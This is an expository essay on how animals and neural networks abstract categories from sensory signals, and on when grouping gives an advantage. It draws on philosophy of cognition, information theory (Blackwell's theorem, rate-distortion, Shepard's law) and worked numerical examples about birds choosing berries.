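# Abstraction from sensory signals in animals and neural networks, and the advantage it gives

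## What it means to respond to a category rather than a signal

In the study of animal behaviour and artificial intelligence, abstraction means forming an internal state that keeps what different cases share and drops or separates out the rest. Its most familiar product is a category, which is a set of different signals or things that an agent treats as equivalent for some purpose. For example, a bird treats many fruits as food, or many shapes overhead as danger. An agent can also react to each signal separately, without using categories. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued that categories give agents an advantage, though they disagree about how large it is and what counts as having a category.

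A bird whose territory holds ten kinds of berry first receives raw signal, which is what its eyes and nose deliver before any grouping, such as the brightness at one point of the retina or the concentration of one chemical. The berries differ in many ways at that level. The bird can learn a separate response to each kind, such as eating the small red ones and leaving the glossy black ones. Or it can learn one category, "edible", along with the marks that usually go with it, and attach eating to the category. It may end up eating exactly the same berries either way, but the category helps when something changes. If an eleventh kind ripens, a bird that has learned only the ten responses has nothing to go on. A bird with the category can guess whether the new berry is edible, though a wrong guess could kill it. And if winter approaches and berries are now for hiding instead of eating, the bird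 with the category has to learn only one new response instead of ten.

### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the case for categories runs as follows.

1. Signals are many and variable. One berry looks different at noon, at dusk, wet, or half behind a leaf.
2. Few of these differences matter for action. In any light the berry either feeds the bird or harms it, and the bird has only a handful of things it can do about that.
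3. An agent that gives one response to all the signals with the same consequence has less to learn, and less to relearn when the world changes.
4. What the agent learned from old cases carries over to new ones that fall under the same category.
5. So agents that group do better than agents that do not.

The second step is true, but the agent still has to find out which differences don't matter. Winter (1998), in *Evolution, Categorization and Values*, separates the dimensions an animal senses, such as colour or bitterness, from the dimensions its survival depends on, such as nourishment and injury. The two need not correspond. With berries they often do, partly because ripening changes both colour and food value, and partly because plants that need birds to spread their seeds have evolved colours that birds can use. Elsewhere the property that is easiest to sense may predict very little,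 and Winter treats every category as a compromise between how available a cue is and how much it predicts.

Similarity alone does not determine which things belong in the same category. *To Cognize is to Categorize* (Harnad, 2005) borrows an example from Satosi Watanabe, in which a cygnet stands between two ducklings. The ducklings are both yellow, but the cygnet and the left-hand duckling both stand to the left of the right-hand duckling. If every feature is listed, including negative and either/or ones, and all are counted equally, the cygnet resembles each duckling exactly as much as the ducklings resemble each other. Things look alike only to an agent that already gives some features more weight than others, and those weights must come from evolution or from the consequences of mistakes, such as eating the wrong berry.

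*The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, Schulz's summary of his 2018 book *Efficient Cognition*, gives the fullest defence of the third step. He argues that an animal that runs on reflexes has to link many perceptual states to the same response. For example, an ape deciding whether to join a coalition would need one link for an offer from five high-ranking individuals made with a hand gesture, another for the same offer made with the eyes, and more for an equally attractive offer from seven lower-ranking individuals. An ape that first "chunks" what it perceives into "attractive coalition" and "offer to join" can attach acceptance to the combination. It then has fewer links to alter when circumstances change, and it can use its neural resources more efficiently. Schulz claims that grouping lets the ape do the same things more efficiently, not that it lets the ape do new things.

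Drayson (2018), reviewing the book, doubts that anyone has measured the saving. In one of Schulz's examples, internal representations reduce sixteen behavioural dispositions to eight. But a table of dispositions is an observer's description of an animal. An animal that takes cover at the sight, smell or sound of a predator does not store the table and consult it. Internal representations also take resources to store, retrieve and manipulate, and there is no agreed unit for comparing these with the resources needed to maintain a reflex. This objection seems right about mental effort. The point about relearning is stronger because it doesn't depend on a theory of effort. If each of ten links changes only through its own experience, the bird needs ten experiences, and with berries some of those are dangerous.

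In *Concept Learning in Animals*, Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues (2008) regard the transfer in the fourth step as the main benefit of concepts. An animal that can recognise a new environment as similar to an old one can apply what it knows and avoid the effort and risk of fresh trial and error. This works only if the similarity is relevant. A bird whose category for edible berries is really "red and round" will treat a poisonous red berry as safe to eat.

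### Three strengths of the claim

The conclusion that groupers do better can mean three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim about abstraction is that grouping signals can help an agent. One comparison would establish this if two agents had the same senses, experience and possible actions, and the one that grouped its signals ate better or learned faster because of it. That would not show that such cases are common.

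A more informative reading is that grouping helps under stated conditions. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Abstraction*, defend a version of this for agents with limited time, data, memory and computing power. Their example is a hiker who is west of a river and whose camp is east of it. "I am west of the river" covers countless exact positions, and the hiker can plan with it (cross, then walk to camp), whereas planning the angle of each leg at each step would be hopeless. Computer scientists call this kind of grouping state abstraction. Ho and colleagues also point out that grouping can go too far, since the simplest representation puts everything into one class and can't support good decisions. Schulz expects grouping to help where the right response depends on more than a few perceptual states, where the animal can work out the response fairly easily, and where the environment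 changes fairly often. Researchers can test a claim like this by varying a condition and checking whether the advantage grows, shrinks or reverses as predicted. A case in which grouping is a disadvantage can then support the claim, if the theory predicts a disadvantage there.

Konidaris (2019), in *On the necessity of abstraction*, comes close to claiming that grouping is the decisive advantage. He starts from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. The program received the legal moves and the board as an eight-by-eight grid, with each square either empty or holding a known piece. A robot with a camera and motors receives only coloured pixels, and three boards in the same position can produce entirely different images because of lighting, angle or the style of the pieces. Konidaris concludes that general intelligence requires the ability to build a suitable abstract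 description for each new problem.

An ability can be necessary for competing without being a decisive advantage, since every serious competitor may have it. Evidence that grouping is decisive would have to compare it with other advantages, such as sharper senses, a larger memory, more experience or a faster body. If grouping is decisive, an agent that loses its categories but keeps everything else should start to lose, and an agent that gains them should start to beat competitors who are better off in other ways. The investigator also needs to identify which agents group signals without relying on which agents win.

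### Pooling, transferable variables and relations

"Abstraction" covers at least three different abilities, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The simplest way to respond to a category is pooling, which means giving many different signals the same response or the same estimate. For example, a taste cell might react to a dozen bitter chemicals and trigger a reflex that spits them out. Nothing inside the animal needs to stand for "poisonous" apart from the spitting, and once the cell has fired, the animal cannot tell which of the twelve chemicals it tasted.

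Neuroscientists call a representation abstract when it encodes a variable in the same way across contexts. If the pattern of activity that marks a berry as edible in the bird's brain is the same for berries on the bush in summer and berries on the ground in autumn, then a rule that correctly identifies edible berries from that pattern in summer will also work in autumn. The usual test, called cross-condition generalisation, is to fit a decoder (a statistical rule that guesses the variable from the recorded activity) in some conditions and measure its accuracy in others. Unlike pooling, such a code need not discard information. The bird's brain can encode the season as well as edibility, as long as the season doesn't change the pattern that marks edibility.

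Zentall and colleagues distinguish relational concepts, such as "same" and "different", from perceptual concepts, whose members share physical properties, and from associative concepts, whose members look nothing alike but are associated with the same outcome. Two identical berries and two identical stones are both cases of "same", though the berries and stones share no physical property that would group them together. An animal therefore could not learn "same" just by grouping objects by their physical properties. Herrnstein (1990), in *Levels of stimulus control*, also places abstract relations last on a five-step scale, after simple discrimination, rote categories, open-ended categories and concepts.

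The word "concept" is best kept for a category that the agent can apply to new cases and use for more than one kind of behaviour. Philosophers often require more. In *The architecture of higher thought*, Weiskopf requires that concepts be able to group things differently from how perception does, so that a thinker can distinguish two kinds of berry that look alike, or count a caterpillar and a butterfly as the same animal. He also requires that concepts be causally autonomous and combine freely with one another.

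### Sterelny's route from cues to beliefs

The philosopher Kim Sterelny, in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), asked when evolution would favour anything more than a reflex. His terms are still used, and Spurrett's *The Natural History of Desire* (2015) explains them clearly. The simplest mechanism is the detection system, which links one cue to one response. A cockroach, for example, runs when hair cells on its body register a gust of air, which often comes from a striking toad. Detection systems take few resources to build and run, but they are easy to exploit. Some predators copy the flash pattern that fireflies use to find mates, then eat the fireflies that come to it.

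Whether one cue is enough depends on the environment. Sterelny calls an environment informationally transparent for an animal when the cues it can sense correspond simply and reliably to the things that matter to it. If all edible berries and no others were red, the animal could find edible berries by responding to red, and would gain nothing from a category beyond that cue. In a translucent environment, the correspondence is complicated, and one thing that matters can map onto many cues. An environment is hostile when other organisms complicate the correspondence because they profit from misleading the animal.

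Cuckoos lay eggs in reed warblers' nests, and a warbler that raises a cuckoo wastes its breeding season, so it has to tell the foreign egg from its own. No single cue is good enough, so the warbler uses the egg's size, colour and shape, when the egg appeared, and whether a cuckoo has recently been near the nest. Sterelny calls this robust tracking, which means following one feature of the world through several different cues. Robust tracking makes only the input side more complex, since all the cues may still feed one decision, to keep the egg or reject it.

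An animal may have what Sterelny calls response breadth. After detecting a predator, for example, it can flee, approach, or carry on with more vigilance. Robust tracking and response breadth together yield a decoupled representation, an internal state that tracks something in the world but does not serve to control any particular behaviour. *Decoupled Representation* (2005), a blog post on his book, quotes Sterelny comparing true beliefs to "fuel for success", a store of information that helps in many different actions. The post contrasts this with an ant that detects oleic acid, a chemical that decaying corpses give off, and carries the source out of the nest. In the ant, a single state means both "there is a corpse here" and "remove it".

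It is hard to show that a single internal state can lead to several responses. Vervet monkeys that notice a martial eagle may hide, get ready to fight or just become more alert. But Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, objects that the monkey may register "eagle close by" and "eagle far off" as separate things and have one fixed response to each. He prefers to call a state decoupled when it leads to different behaviour under different motives. An animal that recognises a fruit tree and goes to it for shade when hot and for food when hungry would qualify. Even then, one has to rule out that the animal follows the shadow in one case and the fruit in the other, with no state for "tree". Frogs seem to work this way, with separate visual pathways for catching prey, avoiding obstacles and escaping threats.

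Sterelny's argument supports only the conditional reading of the thesis. Spurrett stresses that an environment's transparency or hostility alone does not support a general prediction. Selection favours the more elaborate system only where the benefits of better control outweigh the drawbacks and the means of building the system are available. Researchers disagree about how many animals have decoupled representations. Sterelny suspected that they evolved late, perhaps with the great apes, while *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition* (Christensen, 2009) finds them throughout the multicellular animals.

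### If all cognition is categorisation

Harnad goes much further than Sterelny, defining categorisation as "any systematic differential interaction between an autonomous, adaptive sensorimotor system and its world". This excludes sand, which reacts differently to different winds, because the same wind always has the same effect on the same sand, and sand cannot make a mistake. An organism changes with experience and learns to give the same output to the same kind of input. *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), a later essay, describes the ability as learning to "do the right thing with the right kind of thing".

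Harnad illustrates life without abstraction using Funes, a character in a story by Jorge Luis Borges who can forget nothing. Every instant is unique to Funes, and he cannot see why people use the same name for a dog at one moment and for the dog a little later. Harnad thinks a real Funes would be even more impaired, unable to speak or recognise anything, because recognition means picking out some of the input and ignoring the rest. On this view every category is abstract, including "wall" as well as "prime number".

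If every adaptive response counts as categorisation, the thesis risks being true by definition. The cockroach then categorises gusts, and the bird with the list of ten berries categorises too, because "small red berry" already covers thousands of berries that differ in detail. That leaves no creature that doesn't group things to compare with those that do. Weiskopf similarly complains that the word "categorisation", used loosely, covers almost every cognitive process, including the sorting of edges and textures in vision and of speech sounds in hearing. An older version of the worry comes from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. Brandom, explaining Sellars, observes that parrots and artefacts, like people, can reliably respond to red things in one way and to other things in another, so this ability cannot be what distinguishes an observer with concepts.

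Even if Harnad's definition is right, the useful comparison is between agents that group signals differently. They may group more coarsely or more finely, by features that predict consequences or by features that are merely easy to sense, and for one use or for several. For example, either the bird with ten categories or the bird with one could outcompete the other.

### Neural networks in outline

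Artificial neural networks allow the same comparison in a system that a researcher can open up and alter. A network consists of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. With inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the output is

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where the w's are the weights and b is an adjustable constant. The units stand in layers. The input layer holds the raw signal, for instance the brightness of every pixel in a photograph of a berry. Each later layer works on the outputs of the layer before it, and the last gives the answer, say a score for "edible". The layers in between are called hidden layers, and a network with several of them is a deep network.

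Training sets a neural network's weights. In supervised training, the network produces an answer for each of many examples, and a training program compares each answer with the correct one and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Unsupervised training supplies no correct answers, so the network learns whatever structure the inputs have. That can work when the groups are clearly distinct, but Harnad notes that it cannot determine whether a network should sort newborn chicks by sex or by species, because both sortings are correct and only feedback shows which one the occasion calls for. In reinforcement learning, the setting that Ho and colleagues and Konidaris have in mind, the feedback is a reward that follows from the agent's own actions.

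This procedure does not explicitly involve categories. Konidaris nevertheless suspects that deep networks succeed partly through abstraction, because the final decision depends only on what the last layer receives, which favours earlier layers that turn the input into a form suited to that decision. A large enough network could instead memorise its training examples one by one, like the bird with the list.

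To tell whether a network responds to a category or only to a signal, researchers test how well it generalises by holding back some examples during training and measuring its accuracy on them. A high score is stronger evidence that the network responds to the category when the held-back examples differ more from the training examples. Suppose all the edible berries in a set of photographs were in sunlight and all the poisonous ones in shade. A network could then sort every held-back photograph correctly by brightness alone. Brightness would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the category in the training data but not in new settings. Only photographs without that pattern, such as ones of poisonous berries in full sun, would reveal that the network was relying on brightness.

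## Mathematical models of when grouping signals pays

When a bird files a berry under "edible", it keeps one fact about the berry and drops the exact shade, weight and smell. A basic result in information theory makes this look like a mistake. Let S be the state of the world that matters, such as how nourishing the berry is. Let X be the raw signal, and let C be a category that the bird works out from X alone. The mutual information I(S; X) is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about S. Its unit is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. According to the data-processing inequality,

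I(S; C) ≤ I(S; X).

However clever the computation, a category can't carry more information about the berry than the signal it came from.

A bird that makes the best use of its information cannot eat better by knowing only the category instead of the full signal. This follows from a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) give the easy half of the proof in a few lines in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*. A bird with the full signal can work out the category and follow any rule that uses the category alone. Its best rule must therefore do at least as well, whatever the payoffs and however common each kind of berry is. The argument still works if the category contains random errors, in which case statisticians call it a garbling of the signal. Blackwell also proved the harder converse, that if one source of information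 is at least as good as another for every decision problem, the second is a garbling of the first.

Discarding detail therefore never helps an ideal agent. It does no harm when the detail makes no difference to what the agent should do, and otherwise it leads to worse decisions. But the proof assumes that the agent finds its best rule without effort, and, as *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) points out, the agent has to know or estimate how common each state is and how the signal depends on the state. A young bird that has tasted each kind of berry only twice knows neither. Real decision-makers may also be unable to ignore detail that makes their decisions worse. Hoong reports a randomised experiment in which loan specialists saw an AI system's risk score either in full or in a coarsened form. They made significantly better decisions with the coarsened score, though by Blackwell's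 argument an ideal specialist could have coarsened the full score unaided.

If grouping gives an advantage, then, the advantage has to come from scarce experience, from the expense of processing, or from noise.

### Scarce experience

In *Optimal categorization* (2014), the economist Erik Mohlin worked out how coarse an agent's categories should be when it has a limited number of past cases to learn from. The agent sees one feature of an object, x, and has to predict another, y. It divides the range of x into categories, finds the new object's category, and predicts the average y of the past objects in it. Broader categories average over more past cases, so chance affects the prediction less, but they also group objects whose y really differs. Statisticians call this the bias-variance trade-off.

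Mohlin derives that categories should be wider where y varies a lot among objects with the same x, and narrower where the average y changes a lot with x, where objects are common, and when the agent has more past cases in total. On this account, an experienced agent should have finer categories than a novice, and its broadest categories should cover things it rarely meets.

A calculation with berries shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a bird has tasted each of ten kinds of berry n times and wants to estimate how nourishing each kind is. The kinds' true values differ a little, with variance t² = 0.25. Berries of the same kind vary much more, so each taste gives the kind's true value plus noise of variance s² = 4.

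If it keeps ten separate averages, each has an expected squared error of s²/n. If it pools all 10n tastes into one average and uses that for every kind, the expected squared error is

0.9t² + s²/(10n).

The first term is the error from ignoring real differences between kinds, and it stays the same however many berries the bird eats. Its factor is 0.9 because each kind contributes a tenth of the average used to estimate it. The second term is the noise, which is now ten times smaller. With two tastes of each kind, separate estimates have an error of 2.0 and the pooled one 0.425. With a hundred tastes of each, separate estimates have an error of 0.04 and the pooled one 0.229. The two methods are equally good when n = s²/t², which here is 16.

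So far this is a case for using categories early and dropping them later. But the bird has another option, which statisticians call partial pooling. It keeps both the average for each kind and the average for the whole category, and estimates each kind's value as

w × (average for the kind) + (1 − w) × (average for the category),

with w = t²/(t² + s²/n). The weight on the kind's own average is 0.11 after two tastes and 0.86 after a hundred. If the bird already knows the category average, perhaps from earlier seasons, the error is ws²/n, which comes to about 0.22 and 0.034. If it has to estimate the category average from the same tastes, the errors are a little higher but still below those of the other two methods.

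| Tastes of each kind | Ten separate estimates | One pooled estimate | Partial pooling, category average estimated | Partial pooling, category average known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.000 | 0.425 | 0.400 | 0.222 |
| 16 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.138 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.229 | 0.035 | 0.034 |

A bird does best at every stage when it has both the category and the individual signals. Adding the category to the signals helps most when the bird has little experience. After two tastes of each kind, it cuts the error from 2.0 to 0.4. After a hundred, it cuts the error from 0.040 to 0.035, a difference the bird might never notice. After sixteen tastes, a bird with only the category falls behind one with only the signals, which undermines the claim that categories are better than signals.

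The category also helps with an eleventh kind of berry that the bird has never tasted. After two tastes of each of the other ten kinds, the bird's guess at the new kind's value has an expected squared error of 0.475, less than a quarter of the error for a kind it has tasted twice and judged separately.

The calculation depends on the kinds being alike. If the berries' true values had a variance of 4 instead of 0.25, the pooled estimate would lose its advantage after a single taste. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026), which offers an alternative to the psychologist John Anderson's 1991 theory of human categories, describes a similar assumption in that theory: the world divides into separate categories, and features vary independently within each. Squared error is also a poor measure of survival. A bird that shifts its estimate for a deadly berry slightly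 towards the average of nine wholesome ones may die.

Other economists have reached Mohlin's conclusion in different ways. Al-Najjar and Pai (2014), in *Coarse decision making and overfitting*, study decision-makers who choose a coarse rule over a finely tuned one because a rule with many adjustable parts will fit chance patterns in the data. In their model, how coarse the rule should be depends mainly on the amount of data.

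This advantage can persist even for an agent with unlimited experience. Peski's *Prior Symmetry, Similarity-Based Reasoning, and Endogenous Categorization* describes a setting in which new objects and new properties keep arriving, so most combinations of object and property remain unseen however much experience grows. Netflix, for example, had released a database of 100 million ratings of nearly 18,000 films by 480,000 customers, and the average customer had still rated only slightly more than one per cent of the films. In Peski's setting, an agent that doesn't know the probability distribution from which the world came sorts objects into a few large categories with similar known properties, and predicts that members of a category will share the unknown ones. In the long run, it predicts as well as an agent that knows the distribution and uses Bayes' rule.

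Peski's proof assumes a symmetric world, in which the agent has no reason, before seeing any data, to treat any two objects or any two properties differently. Animals rarely start this way, because evolution has already given some features more weight than others. The proof also guarantees only that categories do as well as any method could. If a separate coin toss decided whether each customer liked each film, as in one of Peski's examples, the optimal categories would be as useless as every other method.

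All of these models assume that the agent's choices don't bias the data it learns from. In the berry calculation, for instance, the bird tastes every kind equally often. *Learning to Choose with Categories* (Jehiel and Satpathy, 2024) drops this assumption. Its agent values each class of options by averaging the payoffs it has received from that class, so its choices affect which members of the class it averages over. Suppose the good red berries grow beside blue ones and the bad red berries grow alone. A bird that comes to prefer blue will taste red mainly where there is no blue, so it will taste mostly bad reds and lower its estimate of all red berries. A bird with a separate estimate for each kind would not make this mistake.

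The best grouping can also depend on other agents. In *Categorization in Games*, Jehiel and Mohlin (2025) apply the bias-variance trade-off to players who must predict their opponents and who group situations so that each group has enough observations. *Categorization and Coordination* adds a motive unrelated to accuracy. People who need their predictions to match other people's may do best with coarse categories.

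### The expense of telling things apart

Partial pooling is the better statistical method, but the bird that uses it has to store ten averages as well as the category average, and combine them every time it encounters a berry. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with compression when some errors are tolerable, gives a mathematical account of this kind of demand.

An agent has some set of internal states, and a codebook p(r|x) gives the probability that it represents the state of the world x by the internal state r. A table of numbers d(x, x̃) gives the harm done by mistaking x for x̃. The table need not be symmetric, since mistaking a tiger for a bush is worse than mistaking a bush for a tiger. The rate-distortion function is the smallest amount of information that the internal states can carry about the world while keeping the average harm at or below D:

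R(D) = min I(R; X), over all codebooks with average harm ≤ D.

The rate R(D) is measured in bits, and 2 to the power R(D) is the effective number of categories. An agent that must distinguish 1,024 equally likely states without error needs 10 bits. If the states fall into 32 groups of 32, and confusing members of the same group does no harm, the agent needs only 5 bits to identify the group.

Marzen and DeDeo (2015), in *The evolution of lossy compression*, studied how this number grows as the number of states in the world, N, increases. They gave each pair of states a random penalty for confusing them. The growth depends on the smallest of these penalties, which they call d_min.

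If the agent tolerates an average harm above d_min, the number of bits it needs levels off at a constant as the number of states grows, because some of the new states can be harmlessly confused with old ones. If about one per cent of the other states are interchangeable with any given state, about a hundred categories will do, whether the world has ten thousand states or ten million. For harms that follow an exponential distribution, and a tolerated harm of one per cent of what random guessing would cause, Marzen and DeDeo put the upper limit at 6.6 bits. Cutting the tolerated harm to a tenth of that raises the limit only to 10 bits. Some of the other confusions can be arbitrarily harmful without affecting the limit, because the agent avoids them.

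If the agent insists on an average harm below d_min, it has no harmless synonyms left, and the number of bits grows with the logarithm of N:

(1 − D/d_min) log₂N ≤ R(D).

When D is half of d_min, going from a thousand states to a million raises the minimum from about 5 bits to about 10, or from roughly 32 effective categories to 1,000. Marzen and DeDeo expect evolution to leave organisms near the border between the two regimes. More efficient nervous systems allow finer distinctions, but past the border those distinctions require more resources with every increase in the world's complexity, so selection acts against them.

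These results bear on Drayson's objection that nobody has a unit for comparing the resources that representations and reflexes use. *Weak universality in sensory tradeoffs* (Marzen and DeDeo, 2018) uses the rate, R(D), to set lower limits on neurons, time and energy. If each neuron either fires or stays silent in a given instant, an animal needs at least R(D) neurons to pass on each observation at once. With fewer neurons, it needs more time for each observation. The energy it spends on resetting its sensors is at least R(D) times a factor that depends on temperature. Bits are therefore a common unit, but only for the minimum resources needed. A coding scheme that reaches the minimum generally has to handle long runs of observations together, which is too long a delay for an animal under attack. Real brains may use far more than the minimum.

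The same paper reports that when the world has many states, the number of bits an agent needs depends only on broad statistics, such as the distribution of harm from confusing one state with another. But the best codebook, meaning which states the agent should group together, differs greatly from one randomly generated world to the next. A genome could therefore fix the number of sensory neurons in advance and leave the categories to be learned from experience.

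The codebook may assign one state to several internal states with different probabilities, so its categories can overlap. In *The Information-Processing Perspective on Categorization*, Martínez (2024) argues that recognisable kinds of human categorising, including categorising around a prototype, emerge from the trade-off between faithfulness and the amount of information transmitted, given suitable assumptions about how the examples are distributed and how faithfulness is measured.

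### Shepard's law and Sims's derivation

Limited capacity also offers an explanation of one of the most regular findings in psychology. In an identification experiment, a person or animal learns a different response to each of several items, and the experimenter counts how often the response to item a follows item b. The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that this probability falls off exponentially with the distance between the items in a "psychological space":

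probability of confusing a with b ∝ e^(−d(a,b)).

Chater and Vitányi (2018), in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, review the evidence, including people's confusions of speech sounds and of circles of different sizes, and both people's and pigeons' confusions of colours. Shepard inferred the distances between items from the confusions, by ranking the pairs and finding positions in a low-dimensional space that reproduce the ranking. This method ensures that nearby items are the ones confused more often, so the evidence concerns the shape of the curve. Chater and Vitányi list exceptions to the expected shape. Many experiments produce a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve instead, possibly because the items were hard to tell apart. Confusions can also be lopsided, with people remembering complex shapes as simple ones more often than the reverse.

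Shepard explained the curve as a guess about which unseen items share a consequence with a seen one. A bird that has eaten one poisonous butterfly has to decide how far to extend the lesson. Sims, in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, derives the curve from rate-distortion theory instead. For an agent that minimises the average cost of error with limited capacity, the probability of perceiving x as x̂ has the form

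p(x̂|x) = q(x̂) e^(−aL(x, x̂)) / Z(x).

Here L(x, x̂) is the cost of the error, q(x̂) is how often the agent perceives x̂ overall, Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one, and a is a positive number that rises with capacity. Shepard's measure of generalisation compares confusions with correct responses:

G = √[ p(x̂|x) p(x|x̂) / ( p(x̂|x̂) p(x|x) ) ].

When we substitute the first formula into the second, every q and Z cancels because each appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. If errors in both directions carry the same loss and correct perception carries none, the result is G = e^(−aL(x, x̂)). This is Shepard's law with distance replaced by the loss from an error. An agent with limited capacity will treat things as more alike when confusing them causes less loss.

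Sims fitted the theory to nine published experiments, on tastes, colours, consonants, musical timbres and other stimuli, and it reproduced the exponential curve almost exactly. However, the penalties for errors were estimated from the same confusions, so the fit is less impressive than it looks. Three further predictions test the theory more strictly. The first is that the curve should become flatter when less information gets through. In a classic experiment with consonants at six levels of background noise it did, by about the amount that Sims calculated without adjusting any parameter. The second is that unequal penalties should make confusions lopsided, which happened when people judging the loudness of tones lost more points for overestimates than for underestimates. The third is that any efficient compressor should show the same curve. Sims tested this on JPEG, the standard method for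 compressing photographs, by treating the altered pixels as confusions, and again found an exponential curve.

The JPEG result supports Sims's explanation over Shepard's, since JPEG does not estimate consequences. It also shows that the law implies little about abstraction, because a compression program follows it without having any category that it could use for a new purpose.

The curve can also be derived without efficient coding. Frank (2018), in *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception*, derives it from a few ways in which a perceptual scale can change without changing what it measures. Chater and Vitányi define the distance between two items as the length of the shortest computer program that turns one item's representation into the other's, and prove a version of the law for items too complex to place in a simple space. The evidence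 for the law is stronger than the evidence for any of its explanations. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2024) found strong support for it in 214,200 human judgements of similarity and 390,819 of generalisation, all about natural images. Fang and Sims (2025), in *Humans learn generalizable representations through efficient coding*, extend efficient coding beyond perception. They propose that people learning from reward also keep their internal codes economical, and that this helps explain how they apply what they have learned to new situations.

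### Generalising against identifying

If grouping helps an agent to generalise, it should also make the members of a group harder to tell apart. Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025) quantified this trade-off in *Bound by semanticity*. Their agent sees two items and then a probe. In the similarity test, it has to say which item is closer to the probe. In the identification test, the probe is one of the two items, and the agent has to say which. The agent treats two items as alike if they lie within a fixed distance of each other, and registers no similarity beyond that distance. Let b be the fraction of all possible items that lie within that distance of a typical item, so a larger b means broader groups.

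In the similarity test, exactly one item is within range of the probe with probability 2b(1 − b), and the agent then answers correctly. Otherwise both items look the same to it and it guesses. Its probability of success is

p_S = ½ + b − b².

In the identification test, it fails to separate the items only if the other one is also within range, which has probability b, and then it is right half the time. So

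p_I = 1 − b/2.

With very narrow groupings, the agent identifies items perfectly but generalises at chance. Widening the groupings improves generalisation until b = ½, where each item's neighbourhood covers half the space and the agent scores 75 per cent on both tests. Beyond that, both scores fall. The simple formula for p_S assumes that items are spread evenly through the space. When they are spread unevenly, the agent generalises less well.

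The loss grows quickly when the agent has to handle several items at once. For n items, the probability of correct identification approaches 1/(bn). An agent with b = ½, the best value for generalising between two items, identifies one item among ten about 20 per cent of the time. Nurisso and colleagues suggest that this is why people and large neural networks struggle to track many objects.

They also looked for the trade-off in trained networks. A small network with fifty stimuli and ten hidden units developed a limited range of similarity by itself, and its scores were close to the predicted curves. As they gave relatedness more weight in training, a larger network trained on bird photographs became better at judging which of two species was more closely related to a third, and worse at naming the species. They also asked three small open language models which of two people was born closer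 to a given year, and the models did worse when the year was far from both birth dates.

The trade-off depends on the assumption that similarity fades into noise beyond some distance. An agent that could compute even the smallest similarities exactly would do better on both tests by making its similarity fall off more steeply with distance. Nurisso and colleagues also leave out representations that combine simpler parts. For example, a network that encodes category and identity along separate directions of its activity might avoid much of the trade-off.

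### Noise before and after the grouping

Blackwell's argument concerns an agent that already has the signal and then discards part of it. Grouping can help if it happens earlier, before the information passes through a noisy channel. Rauh and colleagues construct an example that can be restated in terms of a bird feeding from a bush. Three-eighths of the objects on the bush are empty husks, three-eighths are soft berries and a quarter are nuts. The bird gets one unit of food by swallowing a soft berry or cracking a nut, and nothing otherwise. Its brain receives only a 0 or a 1 from a single nerve. Husks always produce a 0, nuts always produce a 1, and soft berries produce a 1 two-thirds of the time.

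When the signal is 0, the object is a soft berry with probability 1/4, so swallowing it yields 1/4 of a unit on average. When the signal is 1, a soft berry and a nut are equally likely, so either action yields 1/2 of a unit on average. Each signal arrives half the time, so the bird averages 3/8 of a unit.

Now suppose that something ahead of the nerve merges husks with soft berries, so that both produce a 0 two times in three. After a 0, the object is equally likely to be a husk or a soft berry, so swallowing yields half a unit on average. After a 1, it is a nut half the time, so cracking also yields half a unit. The average yield has risen to 1/2, although the nerve now carries less information about what is on the bush. The original nerve was accurate about husks, which yield nothing whatever the bird does. Merging them with soft berries made a soft berry more likely to produce the signal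 for swallowing. A nerve that sent 0 for every soft berry and 1 for every nut would raise the average to 5/8, so the gain comes from a grouping that happens to partly correct a badly matched nerve.

Noise also affects when an animal should respond to a cue at all. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, 2024) models an animal that may flee from a predator or stay put, such as a jellyfish that senses touch. A predator is present with probability p. The payoffs are v_h for fleeing from a real predator, v_m for staying when one is there, v_c for staying when there is none, and v_f for fleeing from nothing. The strength of the touch follows a bell curve with variance 1, centred on 0 when there is no predator and on y when there is one. So y measures how well the sensor distinguishes the two cases, and the animal uses energy ky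 to achieve this.

The animal flees when the touch is stronger than a threshold. A neutral threshold would lie at y/2, halfway between the two averages, and the animal's bias x is how far its actual threshold lies above that point. A negative x means the animal flees on weak evidence. The animal stays put with probability Φ(x + y/2) when there is no predator and Φ(x − y/2) when there is one, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

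Its competitor has no sensor and always flees. The two differ only on the occasions when the cue user stays, which gains it v_c − v_f if there is no predator and loses it v_h − v_m if there is. The cue user therefore does better when

(v_c − v_f)(1 − p)Φ(x + y/2) − (v_h − v_m)pΦ(x − y/2) > ky.

Dividing through by (v_h − v_m)p gives the condition for a rare mutant with a sensor to invade:

γΦ(x + y/2) − Φ(x − y/2) > κy.

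Here γ = (v_c − v_f)(1 − p) / [(v_h − v_m)p] is the importance of avoiding needless flight relative to avoiding a missed predator, and κ = k / [(v_h − v_m)p] is the expense of the sensor on the same scale. Turner and colleagues call γ the complexity of the environment and assume that missing predators is the worse mistake, so γ lies between 0 and 1.

With γ = 0.3 and a poor sensor (y = 1), a mutant without bias (x = 0) scores 0.3 × 0.69 − 0.31, or about −0.10, and fails even if its sensor uses no energy. A mutant with a strong bias towards fleeing (x = −1) scores 0.3 × 0.31 − 0.07, or about 0.026, and succeeds as long as κ is below that. It flees 69 per cent of the time when there is no predator, but it misses only 7 per cent of predators instead of 31 per cent, and it still saves some energy when it stays. The unbiased mutant would need a sensor with y of about 1.5 to break even, even if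 the sensor used no energy.

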